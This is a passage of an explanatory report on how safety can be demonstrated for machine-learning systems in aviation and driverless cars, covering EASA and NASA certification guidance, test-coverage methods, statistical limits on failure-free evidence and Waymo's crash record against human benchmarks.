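The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for learned systems, including vision systems, in a 2024 concept paper. It asks applicants to define the operational design domain and show that their test data cover all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". They must also show that small disturbances do not disrupt the network's behavior anywhere in the domain, and evaluate its performance for all pairs of the parameters that describe the domain. The network may not continue to learn in service.

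Covering all pairs of parameter values takes far fewer tests than covering all combinations. Suppose 20 parameters, such as rain, sun angle and runway slope, have ten values each. There are 10^20 combinations but only 19,000 pairs, and each test covers 190 of them. A few hundred well-chosen tests can therefore include every pair. They would still miss most combinations of three values, so they could miss a failure that occurs only when the runway is wet, the sun is low and the markings are fresh.

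EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse the network may perform in service than in development. One classical formula gives this limit as

√[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit does not hold, and d measures how flexible the type of network is. With d and N both at one million, the limit is about 0.83, so the error rate could be up to 83 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing this to 5 points would take about 3.5 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks, and suggests a large separate test set in the meantime. Both approaches assume that the examples come from the same conditions as later operation.

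The concept paper describes formal verification as promising for robustness but notes that current methods appear "limited to local evaluations". It also acknowledges that nobody can list all the backgrounds that may appear in images. For domains with few parameters, it suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals and counting the data points in each resulting box.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) turns this suggestion into a procedure. Engineers first merge related parameters, then work out which depend on each other, remove impossible or harmless combinations, and divide the remaining space into boxes. Coverage is complete when every box contains at least one test. The procedure lists the empty boxes so engineers can create tests for them.

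Stefani and colleagues use the example of VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five variables are relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. Dividing them into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 intervals gives 55,296,000 boxes. They reduce this to 192,000 by fixing the intruder's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advisory.

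Physics reduces the number further. If the aircraft can close the vertical gap at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and a near-collision means passing within 100 feet, a conflict in τ seconds is possible only from relative altitudes up to

100 + 53.3τ feet.

This is 633 feet with ten seconds to go, so the procedure drops boxes with greater separation. It also drops encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 boxes. Nearly two million records from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.62 percent. The simulations were not designed for coverage, but the result shows that the number of records may be a poor measure of a test programme's breadth.

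Stefani and colleagues call the reduction conservative, a description that is convincing for the altitude limit but less so for the other steps. Setting aside two variables removes 99.7 percent of the original boxes, far more than the physical constraints remove. One of those variables, the previous advisory, strongly influenced the ACAS Xu networks. Dropping encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart also leaves a dangerous error untested, since a faulty network could order a descending aircraft to climb back towards the intruder above it.

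A covered box is also weak evidence of safety. Each box here spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second, and a single test checks only one point in it. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and treat coverage as necessary but not sufficient.

They leave domains with many parameters to future work. A camera system would add a difficulty besides the number of boxes, because many different images share the same values for scene parameters such as rain and distance. One picture of a runway at dusk could count as covering its box, even though another at the same distance and in the same light might include a parked truck. Cofer raises as an open question whether the completeness of training data could be measured by scenarios instead of pixels.

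### The state of the rules

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), advises the FAA and industry on the evidence that certification should require. It focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. The recommended evidence includes the requirements, the quality of the data, the network's performance on new and disturbed inputs, and checks that the program running on the aircraft behaves like the trained network. The report leaves to a later revision the question of how much evidence is enough for a function of a given importance.

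EASA also wants evidence collection to continue after approval. In its concept paper, it asks designers to monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain and to record enough data to reconstruct any deviation from expected behaviour. Manufacturers would use records from daily operation to check whether conditions still match their original assumptions. Smoked glass plates served a similar purpose for wings in the 1930s, but engineers then already knew which two quantities to record. A monitor for a vision system may miss a new kind of scene if all the parameters it tracks are within their usual ranges.

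EASA's concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are still in development. EASA's first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

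The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a further draft concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds systems that operate with little or no human intervention, and networks that learn by trial and error, as Boeing's did.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on an industry standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). It was then aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE has also listed a target of 31 December 2026.

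## How much failure-free operation can show

Aviation authorities can set limits on engine shutdowns because engines stop often enough to count. Fatal crashes and catastrophic software failures are much rarer, and a new system's record may contain none. Such a record still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the amount of exposure.

### The 3/t rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and its failures are independent of each other. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which is about 5 percent when λt is 3. If the true rate were above 3/t, a clean run of t hours would happen at most one time in 20. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below

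−ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.003 per hour, or one failure every 333 hours. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing the same test, but this does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this system's rate is below the limit. The calculation also ignores near misses. If engineers measure how close each run came to failure, they can use extreme value theory to take near misses into account.

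*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years. A fleet of 10,000 would need about six weeks, as Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

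More frequent events need much less driving, while more precise claims need much more:

| What the test must show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
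| A rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is high because chance can hide a modest improvement. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and cars that are 20 percent safer would cause about 43. A count of 43 would be just low enough to be statistically significant, but the safer cars would exceed it about half the time. It takes 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent improvement, and 215 billion miles for a 5 percent improvement. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic because the calculations assume that the human fatality rate is known and fixed, although it fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

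For the aviation target of 10^−9 catastrophic failures per flight hour, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one unit running continuously. The target is meant to make such a failure unlikely during the entire service life of an aircraft type. If a type flies 100 million hours in total, 0.1 failures are expected at the target rate, and the test would require 30 times as many hours as the type will ever fly.

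### The limits on ultra-high reliability

Two papers from 1993 describe this problem for software and discuss possible ways around it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed a 10^−9 probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, engineers testing 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

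One possible way around this is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

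Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and runs once a second, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about 10^−8, provided they fail independently. Without independence, the chance could be as high as 1 percent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

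Testing cannot establish, at the level required, that two versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably contain no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed the failures were independent would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300. The same difficulty arises when a conventional monitor checks a neural network, because the situations that cause errors in the network may also be hard for the monitor to detect.

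Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a system with a clean record is likely to keep working. They assume that the observer has no other information. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, each rate λ receives a weight of e^(−λt), the chance it gave of the t clean hours observed. Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over all rates then gives

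t / (t + s).

A system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 91 percent chance of surviving another 100 hours, a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 9 percent chance of surviving another 10,000. A system must therefore have already run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of surviving a billion more.

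Repairs bring diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it may be than the one repaired.

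Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still stand by their message. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini say they did not set a universal numerical limit, since what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

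Western aviation authorities accept compliance with DO-178C instead of asking for a statistical demonstration that software meets the 10^−9 target, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). The UK's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme targets. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

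### Conservative Bayesian inference

The even chance of surviving another t hours applies to an observer who knows nothing else about the system. Engineers usually know how a system works and how it was tested, and they may have proofs of some of its properties. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before considering the operational record. But few experts can justify a complete prior, and when the record contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

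Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that experts can defend. It then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

The version in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) uses only one belief, the probability P that the software contains no dangerous fault. A formal proof can support this belief, though P should be lowered to allow for possible errors in the proof, the specification or the model of the environment. If P is 90 percent, the software has at least a 90 percent chance of never failing dangerously, however long it runs.

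A clean record raises that figure. The software is either fault-free or fails with some probability q each time it has to act, so the chance that n clean uses will be followed by m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

The worst value of q is intermediate, because with a large q the software would probably have failed already, and with a tiny q it would probably not fail soon. With P at 50 percent, the chance of repeating the clean record is at least 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for an observer with no prior knowledge. With P at 90 percent, it is at least 97 percent.

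This suits a small program with a complete specification better than a network that recognises pedestrians, which nobody expects to be free of dangerous errors. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore start from a weaker belief: with probability θ, the car's fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. To be 95 percent sure that the rate is below some higher limit p, the number of miles without a death must be about

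n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

In their example, p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it. The 3/t rule requires 275 million miles. Under their formula, an assessor who is 10 percent confident beforehand that the goal has been met needs 476 million miles. The requirement falls to 273 million at 50 percent confidence, 69 million at 90 percent, and zero at 95 percent.

So the saving comes from the prior, and 90 percent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a very strong belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief might rest on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. Verifying such a subsystem would help only to the extent that it also detects the danger. Proofs of local robustness for the camera network would add little support for the belief.

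The conservative method requires many more miles once failures occur. To show a fatality rate 20 percent below the human rate after 43 deaths, an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence would need 78.9 billion miles. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the assessor would need 6.4 billion. The assessor's stated prior belief allows for a car that is almost perfect or one that is slightly worse than the limit, and 43 deaths are very strong evidence against the almost perfect car.

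The type of failure matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can either intervene needlessly or miss a danger. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions before its first error. If the log records only that an error occurred, the assessor needs roughly 10^10 further correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence. If the assessor knows the type of error, the number rises to about 10^13, assuming that neither type can be arbitrarily rare. Without that assumption, no number of correct decisions is enough. Leaving out the error type can therefore make an assessment that is meant to be cautious too optimistic.

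Operators can also use these methods to set how fast a fleet grows. Bishop and colleagues calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the risk of an accident stays below an accepted level. In the related paper *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive further worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

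With P at 90 percent and an accepted risk of 5 percent, the formula for fault-free software gives a horizon of about three times the past exposure. A fleet that doubles every year drives about as far in the next year as in all previous years together, well within the horizon. A fleet that grows tenfold every year would exceed it, because it would drive nine times as far as in all previous years. Critics object that the early stages still rest on an untested belief, while other road users bear the risk. This objection stands, because the first horizon depends entirely on P.

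### Estimating what has not been seen

A clean record limits the rate of failure but does not indicate how many kinds of situation a system has yet to meet. In the 1940s, Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of problem while working on German codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as

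(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

The reason is that if any one observation is removed from the record, its type is new to the remaining observations only if it occurs nowhere else. The share of observations whose type occurs only once therefore estimates how often the next observation will be of a new type.

Suppose a fleet makes a million trips, its engineers classify each trip by its most unusual situation, and 2,000 types of situation occur exactly once. The chance that the next trip brings a new type is then about 0.2 percent. Over the next 10,000 trips, the engineers should expect about 20 situations that are not in their records.

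The rule assumes that trips are independent draws from the same conditions. Suppose a further 1,000 types each occurred on five trips, but only because five cars passed the same burst water main or fallen tree. Counting incidents instead of trips makes each of these types a single occurrence, which raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The assumption would fail altogether if the cars moved to another city.

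The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide situations into types. "Animal on the road" might occur hundreds of times, while "riderless horse at dusk in the rain" occurs once. If the types are fine enough, every trip is unique and the estimate is 100 percent. The types need to reflect differences that change how the network responds, but these are hard to know in advance for a system with 150,528 inputs. Engineers also have to notice a situation before they can count it.

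A new situation is not necessarily dangerous. For trips of ten miles, the US fatality rate is about one death in 9 million trips. If 0.2 percent of a fleet's trips bring something new, and one in 18,000 of those ends in a death, those trips alone would match that rate. The fleet's safety therefore depends on how well it handles unfamiliar situations, which the Good-Turing rule does not measure.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that surprises on the road may have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of them come from a vast number of very rare types. In Koopman's example, two cars each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first car faces 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, while the second faces 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles.

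Both cars then drive a billion test miles, and each meets about 1,000 dangerous surprises. The first car meets each type about ten times, so its engineers can fix nearly all of them. The second car's surprises are almost all of different types, but they cover only 1 percent of the types it could meet. After its engineers fix those, it still meets a dangerous surprise every 1.01 million miles.

The Good-Turing rule can distinguish these cases because almost no type occurs exactly once for the first car, while about 990 of the second car's 1,000 surprises do. The software faults that appeared once in 5,000 years suggest that heavy tails are realistic, but whether road surprises follow the same pattern would have to be measured. Retraining on one surprise may also help a network handle similar ones, which would make the second car's prospects better than the example implies.

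### Updates, drift and dependence

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. But a driverless car's software changes often, and a retrained network may behave differently on any input. If engineers released a major update every three months and discarded all the miles driven before it, they would need about 5,000 cars driving day and night to reach 275 million miles before the next update.

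Discarding all the evidence from the old version is usually too strict, since developers have reasons to expect an update to be an improvement. Zhao and colleagues calculate how that expectation affects the mileage needed. In their example, the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that justified the original claim. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor no longer has 90 percent confidence that the new version meets the engineering goal. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

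Operating conditions can also change when the system does not, for example when a city rebuilds its junctions or electric scooters become popular. In these cases, no update marks the date after which earlier operating data is weaker evidence.

Dependence between events is harder to allow for. A thousand cars running the same software in the same mild weather provide less evidence than their total mileage suggests. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who has some doubt that successive decisions are independent. As the failure-free record grows, worst-case confidence in the software first rises and then falls towards zero. This is because a very long failure-free run could mean that the software is reliable, or that conditions have stayed easy and the software would fail often in others. The less the assessor doubts independence at the start, the longer the results stay close to those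 of a model that assumes it. Evidence that the record covers varied conditions can therefore be more useful than additional miles.

### Accelerated testing

A simulator can make rare events more common. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 miles, and one such manoeuvre in 1,000 leads to a crash. On the road, such a crash happens once in 100 million miles. A simulator can produce the manoeuvre every 10 miles, 10,000 times as often, and count each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. Crashes then occur once in 10,000 simulated miles, and the estimated rate is still correct on average. This method is called importance sampling.

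It is hard to decide which events to make more common, because a crash may result from a long sequence of moves by several vehicles. To solve this, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues, in a 2023 *Nature* paper, used records of ordinary traffic to train AI-controlled vehicles to choose when to behave dangerously towards the car under test. Dangerous moments are so rare that the vehicles would learn little from them in ordinary training, so the researchers removed the uneventful stretches from the training data. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. The method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those rates, gathering the information in 275 million ordinary miles would take between 2,750 and 275,000 test miles.

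This is a strong reply to the argument that safety testing must take centuries, at least for conflicts between vehicles. The method depends on field data for how often each manoeuvre normally occurs. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as in the records, the estimated crash rate from them will be half the true one, however many simulated miles the car drives. Salako and Muhammad say such methods typically also need validated simulation models.

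A simulator also cannot increase the frequency of an event it cannot produce. Suppose a simulator covers all but the 0.2 percent of ten-mile trips that involve something new, and the car performs perfectly in every simulated test. If one in 1,000 of the trips it does not cover ended in a death, the car's overall fatality rate would still be about 18 times the human rate.

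## Crash records of driverless fleets

The largest record of driverless cars in ordinary traffic comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but the test does not apply because Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. Injuries are frequent enough to compare directly.

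### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes this comparison on its Safety Impact page. The crash data come from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo counts every crash that involved contact with its car, regardless of fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
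|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

If the human rates are exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction in injury crashes runs from 79 to 85 percent. The interval for serious crashes is wider, from 85 to 99 percent, because there were only three such crashes.

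Waymo's researchers calculate the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles driven in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and they raise the injury benchmark because, by one NHTSA estimate, 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. A peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, describes the method as applied to the first 56.7 million miles.

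The correction for unreported crashes makes only a moderate difference. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 percent. The airbag figures do not include this correction.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. In their view, the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The insurer Swiss Re tested part of this objection with Waymo, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so old cars explain little of the gap. Emergency braking mainly stops a car from hitting the one ahead, while Waymo's largest reduction in the number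 of injury crashes is at intersections, where it had 15 against an expected 404. But the benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so the comparison does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.

### The insurance institute's study

Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human total, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, instead removes trivial incidents from the driverless total (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger took their mileage figures for the driverless cars from Waymo, and two of them had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

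Researchers began with 1,692 reports that operators filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Of these, 736 were real crashes on public roads, did not happen under manual control and had a usable description. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo without a driver.

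Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so their crash rate was 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which incidents a person would report. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in the sample would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident a person would report gives 0.5. Waymo would match the human rate if 203 of the 372 were reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers counted. An error that large is unlikely, especially since they counted every "maybe" as reportable.

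Differences in where the cars drive are harder to rule out. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. None happened on roads with a limit above 45, compared with 20 percent for humans. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the researchers could not correct for this.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, and 81 percent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes involving occupied cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbag figures show the same 82 percent reduction as its injury figures.

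The overall reductions in injuries are similar in the two studies, at 81 and 82 percent, but the studies differ greatly on how dangerous San Francisco is for human drivers. Raising the IIHS rates by Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes gives 1.96 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco, the adjusted IIHS rate is 1.87 and Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

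Geography probably explains most of the difference between the IIHS and Waymo benchmarks for San Francisco. IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. With IIHS's lower San Francisco figure, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71 percent. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer for a taxi service concentrated in the city, but the size of the reduction depends on where researchers draw the boundary.

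### Who caused the crashes

Crash rates that ignore fault don't show what the driverless cars did wrong. For *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, a journalist read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The newsletter estimates that the fleet drove at least 100 million miles in that time.

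In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, a vehicle or bicycle hit a moving Waymo. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo. In the remaining four, the fault was mixed or unclear. Where a Waymo may have contributed to a crash, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long.

This review has no human baseline, and Waymo wrote the crash descriptions, so only a rough comparison is possible. If one driver is mainly at fault in a typical two-car collision, the average driver is mainly at fault in about half of their two-car collisions. Waymo's share appears to be far smaller.

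A car that brakes too readily might cause other drivers to hit it, even if the law blames them. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human-driven cars, though with only 13 such crashes the difference could be due to chance. In Waymo's own data, front-to-rear collisions show the smallest reduction of any type of injury crash, at 48 percent.

### Why the death rate remains uncertain

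At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the number of deaths expected over Waymo's mileage is

271.3 million × 1.09 / 100 million ≈ 3.

By late August 2026, Waymos had been involved in three fatal collisions, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Human drivers ran into the Waymo in two of them, and in the third a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown against a Waymo. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that the third happened in Dallas in August, so only two fall within the 271 million miles. If three fatal collisions were expected over those miles, a fleet no safer than average would have two or fewer about 42 percent of the time.

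The national rate is also a poor benchmark. It includes rural roads and freeways, which the fleet seldom uses, and it counts people killed, not vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. In their four urban areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about six involvements over Waymo's mileage, and would have two or fewer by chance about 6 percent of the time. This suggests the fleet is less often involved in fatal crashes, but it is weaker evidence than the injury figures. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too low.

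More driving will help only slowly. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the human fatality rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. The fleet added about 101 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need another 42 years to reach 8.8 billion, though it would take less time if the fleet grew.

Waymo's software also changed throughout the record, and the published rates pool all versions. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent at the end of 2025 and is still 82 percent, although more than a third of the miles have been driven since then. Recent versions have therefore probably done about as well as earlier ones on average. Deaths are too rare for even this rough comparison, because at the national rate only about one would be expected in the newer miles.

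### What US operators must report

Waymo's crash record is unusual because the company voluntarily discloses its mileage, without which crash counts can mislead. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. But Waymo's driverless cars had driven a total of only about 5 million miles there by the end of 2024, and 67 million by mid-2026.

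NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply if the automated system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An operator has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

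An operator must include less serious crashes in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report a crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. Earlier versions of the order covered many more crashes with minor damage, so counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

The order does not require companies to report mileage. Companies may also request confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. To recognise an unanticipated state, an outside researcher would need these three items most.

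In 2025, NHTSA was planning a rule requiring companies to report their fleet sizes and miles, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. Companies still did not have to report miles in July 2026, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

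Tesla reported two injury crashes involving its robotaxis in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but Understanding AI found that the company redacts almost everything important in its crash reports, including the descriptions. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla runs its service, is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/t rule, a fleet with no injury crashes would need to drive about 920,000 miles to show a rate below that benchmark. Tesla's crash reports do not show whether its cars had driven that far. Counting only from August also leaves out the two July crashes.

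Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise, have a separate and much longer record. By late 2024, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the NHTSA reports, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. However, Tesla had more such cars on the road than other companies and collected more crash data from them. Without mileage data, Tesla's share of crashes does not show whether its systems are more dangerous.

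Smaller US operators, including Zoox and May Mobility, publish too little data for a comparison. In China, Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, so those miles add almost nothing to public knowledge of failure rates.

### Average rates and rare states

A crash rate from real traffic covers every situation the cars met, including those nobody had anticipated. It therefore limits how dangerous a common situation can be. With 95 percent confidence, Waymo's injury crash rate is below about 0.8 per million miles. If a situation arises f times per million miles and leads to an injury crash with probability p, then

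f · p ≤ 0.8.

For a situation that arises 100 times per million miles, the probability p that an encounter ends in an injury can be at most 0.8 percent. For one that arises once per million miles, the limit is 80 percent. If a situation arises less than once per 1.25 million miles, the average rate sets no limit on p.

An operator that logs encounters with rare situations can learn more. If a situation arises once in 10 million miles, the fleet will have met it about 27 times. If none of those encounters caused an injury, the 3/t rule gives an upper bound of about 11 percent on p, the probability that an encounter causes an injury. NHTSA's order does not cover encounters that end without a crash, so outside researchers cannot make this calculation from the reports filed under it.

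The average also depends on the mix of conditions. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall. If the fleet drove 5 percent of its miles in snow and its injury rate there were 20 times its present average, the overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 1.31 per million miles. That would still be 65 percent below the human benchmark, but passengers in snow would face a rate of 13.4. Freeway driving is another gap in the record. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that Waymo has suspended all freeway driving after California banned it in that state. The freeway record will therefore not grow for now.

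Koopman argues in Infobae that aggregate safety dashboards can give too little weight to unusual cases. Dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash does not affect the crash rate. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, while their injury rate stayed far below that of human drivers.

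## Case reports of situations nobody had anticipated

Unlike a crash rate, reports on individual events show which combination of conditions the software handled badly, why earlier tests had not revealed the problem, and what the engineers changed.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

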